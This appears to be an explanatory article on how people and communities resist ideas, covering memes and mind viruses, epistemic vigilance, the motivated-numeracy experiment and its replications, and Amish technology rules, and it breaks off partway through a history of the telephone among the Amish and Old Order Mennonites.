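# Memetic immune systems: how communities resist ideas that would displace their members or values

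## What a memetic immune system is

A memetic immune system is the set of habits, motives and social rules by which people and groups resist ideas. A meme is a unit of culture, such as an idea, a practice or a phrase, that spreads as people copy it from one another. The immune system is a metaphor for whatever makes them decline to copy it, such as doubts about the speaker, reluctance to accept an awkward conclusion, or a community's ban on a device or a book. Writers use the term when they worry about an idea that would damage a group or replace its members or values. The term is not part of any established science. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers study most of what it covers under other names, and the phrase has circulated mainly among essayists and on internet forums.

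### From memes to mind viruses

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced memes in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) to show that Darwin's descent with modification applies to more than genes. Tunes, fashions, designs and theories also vary, and people copy some of them more than others. Percival, in the critical article *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?* (1994), accepts the main consequence, that an idea can spread without benefiting its carriers. Dawkins's example was celibacy, which people pass on even though it does little for the genes of those who adopt it. Even an idea that kills its carriers can survive if they pass it on first.

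*The Selfish Gene* compared a meme in a brain to a virus in a host cell, and Dawkins developed the comparison at length in a later essay, *Viruses of the Mind* (Dawkins, 1991). He named two qualities that make an environment friendly to a self-copying parasite: a readiness to copy information accurately and a readiness to obey the instructions it contains. Cells and computers have both, and human brains have them to a lesser degree. Brains copy well enough for a New Yorker to tell a Bronx accent from a Brooklyn one, and they obey well enough for most children in the world to follow their parents' religion, which was his chief example of a mind virus. A child has to absorb a language and a culture within a few years and cannot stop to examine each item, so the openness she needs for learning also makes her accept whatever else adults tell her. An interview in Mother Jones (1997) makes the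 general argument that anyone whose rule is to believe whatever other people say is open to parasites. Dawkins gave the essay as a lecture in November 1992 and published it in a book the next year, according to Wikipedia's *Viruses of the Mind*.

Immunity is a small part of the essay. Dawkins likened children to "immune-deficient patients" and scientific reasoning to anti-viral software. He also described crudely vaccinating his own hard disk by leaving the disabled shell of a computer virus on it, hoping that later copies would register the machine as already infected. He wrote very little about how an adult throws off a bad idea, though he mentioned the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who gave up the Catholic priesthood because he could no longer tolerate the contradictions in its doctrine.

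The missing half of the metaphor appears in a brief 1994 note, *"Intellectual immune systems" or "intellectual self-defense"*, on the website of the statistician Cosma Shalizi. The note describes the skill as knowing a bad idea when you see one, credits "intellectual self-defense" to Noam Chomsky, and adds that Dawkins ought to use "intellectual immune systems" if he doesn't already. LessWrong, a forum whose members write about rationality and AI, later gave the term a topic page, *Memetic Immune System*, which consists of one passage by Phil Goetz. Goetz writes that a culture's "antibodies" are often illogical blind spots that let people live with a dangerous idea without acting on it. The meaning has thus shifted from good judgement, in the 1994 note, to something that protects people partly because it is not judgement at all. The broad definition above covers both. More recently, the AI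 researcher Jan Kulveit has examined in memetic terms the view that AI should replace humanity.

### Checking, motives and group rules

Epistemic vigilance is the ordinary checking of a message's plausibility and of its source's competence and honesty. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a suite of mental mechanisms for it, since communication is worth having only if listeners can limit the damage from mistakes and lies. A reliable source must be competent, meaning she has real information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with this audience. Both qualities vary with circumstances, so someone might trust a friend about Japanese prints but trust her less when she is selling one.

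The rest of the checking concerns content. To understand a remark, a listener has to recall a few related beliefs, and if the remark conflicts with them, she examines it more closely. What she does next depends on how far she trusts the speaker and how firmly she holds the belief. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, she dismisses the claim. If a man she took to be in his early twenties tells her that he is 29, she corrects her estimate. If she is confident in both the speaker and her own belief, she has to revise her view of one or the other, and she usually needs conscious thought to decide which.

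Young children are less gullible in experiments than Dawkins's essay suggests. Sperber and colleagues review studies in which three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before and who seemed well-meaning. In another study they review, most three-year-olds trusted what they saw over a series of false judgements from adults working for the experimenters. By four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

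Researchers disagree about whether this checking runs all the time. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal indicating whether it was true or false. Participants whom they distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests that the mind accepts statements first and rejects them afterwards. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody in the experiment had a reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", they found no automatic acceptance. The philosophy paper *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* nonetheless sides with Gilbert, arguing that people who take in information under mental load go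 on to use it as a premise in further inferences. If that is right, rejection takes effort, and people have weaker defences when they are tired or distracted.

A person may also be able to judge an idea but unwilling to accept it. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach. The motive may be money, comfort or pride, and when it is one's place in a group, psychologists call the reasoning identity-protective cognition. Confirmation bias is the related habit of seeking and reading evidence in favour of what one already thinks. According to Sperber and colleagues, this habit needs no special motive, because reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging their arguments, so people routinely look for support for their own side. This divides the work efficiently among people who disagree and want the right answer, but in a group that already agrees,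 nobody looks for opposing arguments, and the shared view hardens, sometimes into fanaticism.

Groups add rules, sanctions and boundaries that settle who may speak with authority, what members may read or use, and what happens to a member who takes up a forbidden idea. They need these partly because a person alone is bad at judging an idea that seems to come from everyone. A thousand people who agree are strong evidence only if they reached their view independently. Sperber and colleagues point out that often each person has instead trusted the previous one in a chain, the content has changed along the way, and nobody can name the source. People readily notice such problems in conversation but seldom across a whole population.

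Some group rules serve accuracy. Courts cross-examine witnesses, and journals send papers to reviewers. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, a paper about the newspaper press, defines the institutions in its title as social systems whose function is to supply testimony good enough for an audience to update its beliefs on. Other rules protect an authority or a creed. Sperber and colleagues call this dogmatic vigilance and deny that it is epistemic at all. In *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer describes a circle of believers who did not welcome dissenters and made it hard even for a neutral observer to attend their officially public meetings. Boyer asks how people who can normally check claims come to stop doing so in such company. Excluding critics is plausibly part of the answer, because members then don't hear the arguments they would otherwise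 have to evaluate.

### False, harmful and displacing ideas

An idea can be false, harmful or displacing, and these properties are easy to confuse. A false idea misdescribes the world. A harmful idea leaves people worse off if they accept it. A displacing idea is one whose acceptance would replace a group's members or its values, whether or not the idea is true. An idea can be false but do little damage, like the tooth fairy, or be true but able to do great harm, like an accurate recipe for a poison. At Jonestown in Guyana, the preacher Jim Jones promised his followers that they would meet "in another place" and persuaded more than 900 of them to drink cyanide. Dawkins uses the case to show how far credulity can go. The idea was harmful, and it was also displacing because the sect ended when its members died.

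The abolition of slavery was also a displacing idea. It overturned the values of slaveholding societies, and it was right. Those societies used every kind of defence against it. Slaveholders, whose fortunes depended on slavery, attacked the honesty of abolitionists, and several Southern states of the United States made it a crime to circulate abolitionist writing. Judged only by how well it kept an idea out, their memetic immune system succeeded for decades. So neither a group's resistance to an idea nor the threat the idea poses to the group is evidence against it. Resistance is not evidence for the idea either, because people also resist a lot of nonsense. Whether a set of values deserves to survive has to be argued separately, on its merits.

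### Two errors and a worked filter

Any filter for ideas can fail by false acceptance, which lets a harmful idea in, or by false rejection, which keeps a sound one out. Suppose 100 new ideas reach a community, 10 harmful and 90 sound, and the community rejects 80% of the harmful ones and 30% of the sound ones. It stops 8 harmful ideas and lets in 2, but it also rejects 27 sound ones, so 27 of its 35 rejections are mistakes.

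That looks like a poor result for a filter that catches four harmful ideas in five, but it is mostly due to the mix of ideas that arrive. If 50 of the 100 were harmful, the same filter would reject 40 harmful ideas and 15 sound ones, so only 15 of its 55 rejections would be mistakes. Habits that protected a group from swindlers may therefore lead it to reject many sound ideas from honest strangers, even though its members' judgement is no worse than before.

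Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such decisions, separates two features of a filter. Discrimination is the ability to tell good items from bad ones. Response bias is a general readiness to reject (or to accept), whatever the item. The usual measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of harmful ideas rejected) − z(share of sound ideas rejected),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from its mean. For the community above, d′ = 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. Now suppose that a scandal frightens its members into rejecting 90% of harmful ideas, and that they have learned nothing new about telling the two kinds apart. Discrimination stays at 1.37, and the formula then fixes the price: they will reject about 47% of the sound ideas as well. The table sets this community beside one that has learned to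 judge better. All the figures assume 10 harmful ideas and 90 sound ones.

| Filter | Harmful ideas stopped | Sound ideas rejected | Mistakes among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (d′ about 1.37) | 8 | 27 | 27 of 35 (77%) |
| More suspicious, same discrimination (d′ about 1.37) | 9 | 42 | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| Better discrimination (d′ about 2.56) | 9 | 9 | 9 of 18 (50%) |

Both changes stop a ninth harmful idea, but they differ by 33 in the number of sound ideas they stop. Counting only the harmful ideas stopped would miss this difference. Any campaign to make people more resistant faces this problem, because a test that contains only bad items cannot distinguish better judgement from general distrust.

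More suspicion is sometimes worthwhile, however. The original filter is better than no filter if one harmful idea harms the group more than about 3.4 times as much as the loss of one sound idea (27 divided by 8). The more suspicious filter stops one more harmful idea but also blocks 15 more sound ones, so it improves on the original only if a harmful idea does more than 15 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. That seems unlikely for a fad diet. For what Jones preached at Jonestown, the more suspicious filter would be an easy choice if anyone could have known in advance which sort of idea was coming.

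### Whether people are easy to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the 2010 paper on epistemic vigilance, argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. People who talk about mind viruses assume the opposite, that the common error is accepting false ideas. Mercier makes his case in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

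Mercier starts from an evolutionary argument, which he credits to Dawkins and a colleague, that communication must on average benefit both senders and receivers. If receivers mostly lost by it, they would evolve to stop listening, much as cave-dwelling animals lose their sight, so gullibility could not be stable. Mercier also rejects the picture of an arms race in which credulous ancestors slowly grew wary. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to help them find something, because they live among others whom they have little reason to trust. If the common ancestor was more like a chimpanzee in this respect, humans began as sceptics and could become more open because they had learned to check what they were told. He therefore prefers the name "open vigilance".

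Mercier cites two sorts of evidence. In laboratory studies, people who have a strong but mistaken intuition about a logical puzzle change their minds quite readily when given a good argument. Outside the laboratory, Mercier (2017) surveyed the record of preachers, demagogues, propagandists, political campaigns and advertisers, and concluded that mass persuasion rarely moves opinion far. He told 80,000 Hours that nearly all people who refuse vaccines or believe in conspiracies have heard the accurate version somewhere and rejected it. On that reading, they show false rejection as much as false acceptance.

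Mercier's critics accept much of this. A *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* on the site Traditions of Conflict agrees that people tend to resist new ideas, but argues that he underrates how well self-interested manipulators can do. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, raised the problem that vigilance evolved among acquaintances, while people now hear claims from strangers who have researched how to persuade them. Mercier granted this mismatch and compared it to diet, where people surrounded by cheap calories overeat by less than one might fear. He also argued that many loudly expressed beliefs are shallow. An employee with real evidence of a crime at work tends to keep quiet out of fear, while people who say that the CIA is murderous and all-powerful seldom act as if they are afraid of it.

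That last argument is a good one for most conspiracy talk, but Jonestown is the obvious exception. The findings on mass persuasion are also limited, because they concern average effects on large audiences, most of whom had no tie to the persuader. A message that leaves nearly everyone unmoved can still recruit a few hundred people who reorganise their lives around it. The findings are weaker evidence about persuasion by someone close and trusted, or by a conversation partner who can answer each objection as it comes. In the same interview, from about 2024, Mercier dismissed most fears about AI-made misinformation. Researchers have since tested AI systems as conversational persuaders, so there is now newer evidence for judging his forecast.

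### Objections to the metaphor

Complaints about the vocabulary began early. The Skeptic's *Notions of belief* (1992) protested that Dawkins "talks in metaphors, but never admits it". Its author had first heard of memes from a collector of computer-crime statistics, who made them sound like a supernatural power that takes over a host. *Memes*, a paper from a London School of Economics project on how facts travel, goes further and argues that nobody can say how large a meme is, since the philosopher Daniel Dennett's list of memes includes both the *Odyssey* and the alphabet. It adds that memes, unlike genes, have no physical location, and that supporters compare memes to genes or to viruses as the argument requires. On its account, if "meme" just means "idea" in a broad sense, the word adds little, and if it means something that invades a host, it seems to leave the host no free will or responsibility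 for what he believes.

Defenders have answers to some of this. *Memes* itself concedes that the biologist George Williams defined the gene in almost as circular a way, as whatever stretch of chromosome lasts long enough for selection to act on it, and biology managed despite the circularity. Percival, himself a critic of the idea of mind viruses, thinks that critics who list the differences between culture and genetics miss the point, because the claim is only that two processes are similar. Dawkins admitted in his essay that the analogy "is not that precise". For the study of how groups resist ideas, the modest sense is enough. When a community refuses the telephone, one can describe who refused it, why, and what they gave up by doing so, without deciding what counts as a single meme.

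The claim that mind viruses are incurable has more substance. Dawkins wrote a mock medical list of symptoms, including conviction without evidence, pride in that lack of evidence, a love of mystery for its own sake, and hostility to rival faiths and to scientific reasoning. He argued that such beliefs protect one another from doubt. Percival replied that these protections are weak and that some of Dawkins's symptoms are virtues. He also argued that truth and logic help a message spread, so scientific theories make better memes than absurd doctrines do. Kenny's departure from the priesthood supports Percival, because a contradiction eventually moved him despite his strong reasons to overlook it, but absurd creeds have lasted for many centuries, which supports Dawkins at least on how long a cure may take.

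Percival's article also recalls what Karl Popper called "immunizing stratagems", moves by which believers rescue a theory from refutation. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, predicted that the world would end in 1914, then reinterpreted that date as the year Christ was crowned in heaven. This kind of immunity is a vice because it shields a doctrine from criticism, whereas a memetic immune system shields people from a doctrine. In practice, the same behavior can do both. A believer who shuns rival faiths and distrusts scientists shows a symptom on Dawkins's list, but he also has a working memetic immune system. We can't tell from his behavior alone which description is better, because that depends on whether the ideas he shuns are sound.

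The most serious objection is that calling an idea an infection avoids asking whether it is true. The diagnosis explains why someone believes the idea but ignores any reasons they might have. *Memes* traces this problem to the theory itself. A meme succeeds by spreading, whether or not it is true, and if the standards by which people judge ideas are also memes, nobody has independent grounds for calling one idea a virus and another a discovery. Darwinism could then be called a virus as readily as Catholicism. *Richard Dawkins*, a short page on the same site as the 1994 note, remarks that the virus essay recasts attacks on religion as old as Spinoza and Voltaire. Those older attacks, however, had to argue that religion was mistaken.

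Dawkins addressed this problem in a section of his essay. Science is not a virus, he wrote, because good programs spread when people evaluate and recommend them, while a virus spreads only because it carries the instruction to spread. Scientists select ideas for testability, evidential support, consistency and the like. *Memes* argues that once truth is a reason for selecting ideas, the theory loses its appeal and we are back to ordinary ideas. Both points seem right, and together they limit the metaphor's use. Dawkins's distinction is real, but applying it requires first finding out whether people had good reasons to accept the idea, and by then the word "virus" only reports the result. Applying such a label before finding that out can do real damage. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a mental disease, which he named drapetomania.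 Slaveholders who accepted the diagnosis had no need to ask whether the runaways had a reason to leave.

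## The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

Slaveholders had good reason to want Cartwright's diagnosis to be true. Psychologists have long tried to measure how much such a wish affects the way a person interprets evidence. Their best-known attempt used four numbers about a skin cream.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the general theory in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In her account, people who want to reach a conclusion look for a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer, and they give up if they can't find one. Their wish influences which memories they call up and how hard they look for flaws. In one of her experiments, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article warning that caffeine endangered women's health. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the article, coffee drinking made no difference. If Kunda is right,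 motivated reasoning is a limited defence, because strong enough evidence leaves people without a respectable argument for the conclusion they want.

### Why rejecting a fact can be sensible

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, applied the theory to politics. Suppose a rancher lives in a county where nearly everyone opposes gun control, and he reads a careful study finding that banning concealed handguns reduces crime. If he wrongly dismisses the study, he loses almost nothing, since his one vote won't decide the law and his opinion doesn't affect the crime rate. If he accepts it and says so, his neighbours may stop trusting him and his customers may go elsewhere. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that such a person is better off rejecting the study even if it is right. A liberal in a city where everyone favours gun control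 has the same incentive to dismiss a study that finds the opposite. When everybody acts this way, the country cannot agree on the facts it needs to make good laws, and everyone is worse off.

This is identity-protective cognition, and it is sensible only in a practical way. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) point out that a belief's practical benefits don't make it reasonable on the evidence. They also question whether those benefits outweigh the harms as often as Kahan supposes. Scepticism about Covid vaccines became a mark of membership in some conservative American groups, and it could lead to a sceptic's death. Kahan's argument is most convincing where a person's mistaken belief does that person no harm, as is nearly always the case with gun laws or nuclear waste.

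Few factual beliefs become signs of group loyalty. Kahan and colleagues observe that Americans do not divide into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and that on such questions people at every level of scientific understanding usually follow the best evidence. The theory therefore describes a defence that people use for only a small number of beliefs.

### The table

In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues recruited 1,111 American adults through the polling firm YouGov and gave each of them one problem. Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes. In the problem, researchers gave the cream to one group of patients and not to another, and two weeks later counted how many in each group had got better or worse. The problem included a warning that rashes sometimes clear up or worsen on their own.

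| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

The tempting answer is that the cream works. Far more of its users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and far more users than non-users got better (223 against 107). But the comparison of 223 with 75 ignores the untreated patients, and the comparison of 223 with 107 ignores the fact that the treated group was more than twice as large. The right method is to compare the share of each group that improved:

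- with the cream, 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298, or about 75%
- without the cream, 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128, or about 84%

Patients therefore did better without the cream. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped. In that version the cream was effective, since 25% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 16% of those who didn't.

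The remaining participants read that a city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. Researchers had compared cities with such a ban and cities without one, and counted how many saw crime fall or rise over the next year.

| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

Someone using the shortcuts here would conclude that the ban cut crime, but in the table, cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise (25% against 16%). As with the cream, swapping the headings reverses the answer. The arithmetic is also the same, so if participants did better or worse on this problem depending on their politics, the difficulty of the sum could not explain it.

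### What the most numerate people did

Participants also took a test of numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. The average score was 3.7 out of 9. Kahan and colleagues used the scores to test two competing theories of why people disagree about politically charged facts. If the cause is poor understanding of evidence, politics should sway the most numerate people least. If people are instead protecting their place in a group, politics might sway the most numerate people most, because they can use their skill for that purpose.

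Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong, more than would be expected from guessing. In the skin-cream versions, politics made no difference, and three-quarters of those in the top tenth for numeracy found the right answer. In the gun-control versions, only 57% of the top tenth did. The next table shows the approximate chance of a correct reading for typical partisans who scored 3 or 7 on the numeracy test, calculated from the regression coefficients in the paper's appendix.

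| Participant | Correct when the ban cut crime | Correct when the ban raised crime |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat, low numeracy | 40% | 35% |
| Liberal Democrat, high numeracy | 72% | 46% |
| Conservative Republican, low numeracy | 19% | 63% |
| Conservative Republican, high numeracy | 20% | 86% |

Every group did better when the right answer suited its own side. Higher numeracy made liberals 32 percentage points more likely to notice that the ban had cut crime, but only 11 points more likely to notice that it had raised crime, and the 11-point gain is within the margin of error. By the paper's estimate, partisans with low numeracy were 25 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited them, and partisans with high numeracy were 45 points more likely. This 20-point increase in the gap is the "motivated numeracy" effect that made the paper famous, but its margin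 of error is 16 points, so the data are also compatible with a very small effect.

Kahan and colleagues explain the result by selective effort. If the large numbers in the table seem to show that the ban cut crime, a numerate liberal is satisfied and stops there, even though the proportions show the opposite. If the large numbers seem to show that the ban raised crime, she is suspicious, works out the proportions and finds that her first reading was wrong. A less numerate liberal may be just as suspicious but can't do the calculation.

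Glüer-Pagin and Spectre object that this story contains "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". Kahan defines motivated reasoning as weighing evidence by whether it suits one's group. But the liberal who does the division gives the evidence its proper weight, and the one who stops early makes the same mistake as most people who see the table. This is a fair point against Kahan's definition, but it matters less for how groups resist ideas, because people who check only unwelcome claims will catch the errors in their opponents' arguments and miss those in their own.

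The headline result relies on the share of correct answers, which combines a person's skill at reading the table with their leaning towards one answer, as a reader commented under the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). The two can be separated because the experiment used both versions of the table. Averaged over both versions and both parties, the low-numeracy partisans in the table above gave their own side's answer about 62% of the time and were right 39% of the time. For the high-numeracy partisans, the figures are about 73% and 56%. The more numerate participants leaned further towards their own side but were still more accurate than the less numerate, so "the smarter people are, the more politics misleads them" is a poor summary even of the original data.

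### Attempts to repeat the result

In the earliest published failure to replicate Kahan's result, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that students read tables in ways that favoured their politics, but did not find that numeracy made this worse. Kahan complained by email that their study was too small and too different from his to count as a failed replication. One of the two researchers at first agreed that they hadn't failed to replicate any specific study of his, but then wrote that he stood by the report. *Failure of failure to replicate* reprints the correspondence. The psychologist Mark Brandt agreed with Kahan on the main point. Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, explained that only 1% of the study's 66 students were conservative, which is too few to learn much about conservatives.

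Larger studies followed in several countries. Nurse and Grant found the effect in Australia with data about climate change. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a version about immigration. They reproduced the motivated numeracy effect but found no greater polarisation among the most numerate. In Sweden, Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues found that numeracy protected people somewhat against bias when the table concerned immigration and crime. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the original experiment on a large scale, with the analysis fixed in advance. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list this replication among the studies that did not find the effect, while Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand call its results mixed.

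Kahan and Peters usually replied to such failures that the effect needs a large sample that resembles the American public. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed the study in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* to meet that requirement. They used a panel recruited by random selection to represent the United States, and checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that it was good enough. Each of their 2,355 participants, more than twice the original number, saw Kahan's four numbers attached to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

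Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them, with an estimated difference of 0.2 of a percentage point. On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the pattern was the reverse of the original. People below the median in numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics, and people above it only 2 points, although this contrast could be due to chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original, and that could also be due to chance.

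Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 American adults from an online marketplace for small jobs, a less representative source. They found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by their prior beliefs about gun control, but not when they sorted them by party and ideology. They also drew the same figures as shaded lines of equal length, one for each group of cities or patients, so that participants could compare proportions by eye. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines than with the table, and the lines helped equally whether the data supported or contradicted a person's politics. That is hard to reconcile with the view that partisans mostly do not want to know the answer. Much of the apparent resistance in the original experiment was probably difficulty with fractions.

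Stagnaro and colleagues ran the strongest of these studies, because their sample answers the objection Kahan's side raised. Their study leaves little reason to think that evidence polarises numerate people in general more than less numerate people. The simpler finding, that people read data in favour of their own side, has held up much better.

### Prior beliefs without a motive

Even the plainer finding may not show motivated reasoning. In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that people with different politics usually hold different beliefs before they see new evidence, and that those beliefs alone could produce the pattern.

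A small calculation shows how. Suppose a woman is 80% confident that any study of handgun bans will find that they cut crime. She works through the table and concludes that it shows a rise, but she knows that she gets such problems right only 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which combines earlier expectations with new evidence, the chance that the table really shows a rise is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38, or about 37%.

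Her best answer is therefore that the ban cut crime and that she made a mistake in her calculation. A man who does the same calculation just as reliably, but was 80% confident of a rise beforehand, should put the chance of a rise at about 90%. They give opposite answers to the same table, even though neither wants a particular answer to be true. A teacher also relies on prior beliefs when she rechecks a pupil's calculation because it makes a house weigh two grams.

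This does not explain why numeracy would widen the gap. If the woman were right 95% of the time, she should trust her own reading (the chance of a rise would be about 83%), so skill should reduce the influence of prior beliefs. The objection must also assume that people who reason well rely more heavily on their prior beliefs. Yu and Opfer's result fits this assumption, but Stagnaro and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it.

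Kahan and colleagues themselves used prior beliefs to explain a result they had not predicted. A participant of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban raised crime than when it showed that the ban lowered crime. They suggested that many people on both sides expected a ban to be useless. If expectations can change answers that much, they could plausibly explain some of the gap between the parties too.

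In a reply quoted by Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, Kahan grants that partisans' readings match their prior beliefs, but says the match is misleading because the wish to stay in good standing with the group produces both. That may be true, but people can also come to believe something without any such wish, by growing up among people who believe it and hearing mostly their evidence. An experiment that sorts people by party cannot distinguish between these explanations. Stagnaro and colleagues came closer by asking participants for their beliefs in advance. When those beliefs were taken into account, the advantage of a congenial answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This favours Kahan, although a short survey question measures belief crudely, and prior beliefs it missed could explain some of the remaining 8 points.

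A better design gives people a message that their prior beliefs cannot help them judge. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes such an experiment. Participants answered factual questions on topics such as crime and immigration, each time giving a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and they had to say which was more likely. By their own estimate the message was as likely to be true as false, so their beliefs gave them no reason to trust or distrust it. They still trusted messages that favoured their own party more than messages that favoured the other, which is much harder to explain without a motive. The size of a participant's bias also accounted for 13% of the variation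 in answers, whereas age, gender, race, education, income, religion and the political leaning of the home state together accounted for 7%.

### Corrections that backfire

If people merely discount unwelcome evidence, enough of it should eventually persuade them. A false belief would be better protected if corrections strengthened it. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a "backfire effect" in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students mock news articles, one of which quoted President George W. Bush in a way that implied Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. For some students, the article went on to report that American inspectors had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely than conservatives who did not to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. A correction about tax cuts also backfired among conservatives, but an unwelcome correction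 for liberals, about stem-cell research, had no effect on them.

The finding became popular with journalists, and it discouraged some people from correcting falsehoods. Larger tests mostly failed to replicate it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants, and none backfired. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments for *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) and found that people who read evidence against their views tended to move slightly towards it. Some believers in conspiracy theories have likewise become less convinced of them in conversations with AI models. Corrections may still backfire with particular people or in particular arguments, but most people don't respond that way.

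Nyhan and Reifler accepted this, and joined Porter and Wood in a further study, *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020). They showed Americans a correction of Donald Trump's claims about rising crime in his 2016 convention speech. His supporters' beliefs about crime became more accurate, but they thought no less of Trump. So a group can accept a corrected statistic without losing members or giving up its values.

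In surveys, identity-protective cognition looks like a real but modest defence. It shifted answers by 8 or 9 points in the best replication of Kahan's task, and most people still accept a plain correction. But Kahan's theory is about how friends and neighbours treat someone who goes against the group, and they can't see how a person answers an anonymous questionnaire. The surveys can measure only the habits people have already formed. The pressure should be much stronger where other members can see what people read and own, and can punish them for it.

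## How Amish and Haredi communities decide which technologies to admit

The Amish, a Christian people of North America who travel by horse and buggy, follow rules that their own congregations set. Strictly Orthodox Jews, known as Haredim, follow comparable rules issued by their rabbis. Both groups mostly regulate devices and seldom rule on single ideas. Some violations are therefore easy to see, since anyone walking past an Amish farmhouse can tell whether a telephone wire runs to it. Regulating devices also saves both groups from judging everything a telephone or a chatbot might tell a member, but it guarantees some false rejections, because a ban on a device also keeps out whatever useful things it would have brought.

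### How an Amish district makes a rule

An Amish church district is a congregation of roughly sixteen to twenty households, led by a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. Its rules, the Ordnung, are almost always unwritten. According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, the rules cover technology as well as the cut of clothes, hairstyles and carriage design, and they differ between districts.

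According to the historian Nolt in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, Amish church members review their rules, the Ordnung, twice a year before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The procedure favours the existing rule, and two objections may be enough to keep it. A bishop can't decide for the church, but he manages the agenda of members' meetings, so he can overlook something new while it spreads or delay a vote on it.

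Amish church members have usually seen a device in use before they vote on it. A carpenter starts using one, and his neighbours discuss it and look at what nearby districts allow. After some months or years, the church may accept the device or ask him to give it up. Vague rules allow such trials. A district might forbid telephones in the home without saying whether a phone may stand in a workshop beside the house or must stand at the end of the lane.

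During the trial, members look mainly at how the device changes their dealings with one another. In an Amish book of questions and answers, the objection to cars is that family members drive off in all directions and lead separate lives. Because they see independence as the danger, many districts let members use things they are forbidden to own. A shopkeeper may rent a building with electric light, and a man may pay a non-Amish driver for a ride. The rules are strictest in schools, which mostly have a clock, a stove and a hand pump, and loosest on building sites far from home.

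Amish members promise at baptism, usually as young adults, to obey the Ordnung. They know that breaking the vow can bring discipline and perhaps excommunication, as Elizabethtown College explains. Excommunication leads to shunning, in which other members, including close relatives, may refuse to eat at the same table as the offender, do business with him or accept a ride from him until he confesses and returns. Young people who leave before baptism have made no vow and usually aren't formally shunned.

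### The telephone

Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, put telephones in their homes in the early 1900s. Gossip over the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the families disconnected their phones together. The church had decided that a telephone removes the expressions, dress and silences by which people understand one another face to face. Members still needed a phone occasionally, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of lanes or along fences. Business owners later moved theirs closer to their workshops. Nolt found Amish shops that advertised a half hour in the early morning as the best time to call, because the owner stood beside his outdoor phone then.

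The Old Order Mennonites, a related horse-and-buggy church, had the same argument over the telephone with a different result. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* recounts how Bishop Jonas Martin of Lancaster County preached against owning telephones, but in 1905 forbade only the ownership of telephone-company stock. Two years later he formally conceded, after the oldest and most conservative deacon in his district pleaded with him. Some leaders thought the telephone was not worth splitting the church over, but both churches suffered divisions over it.

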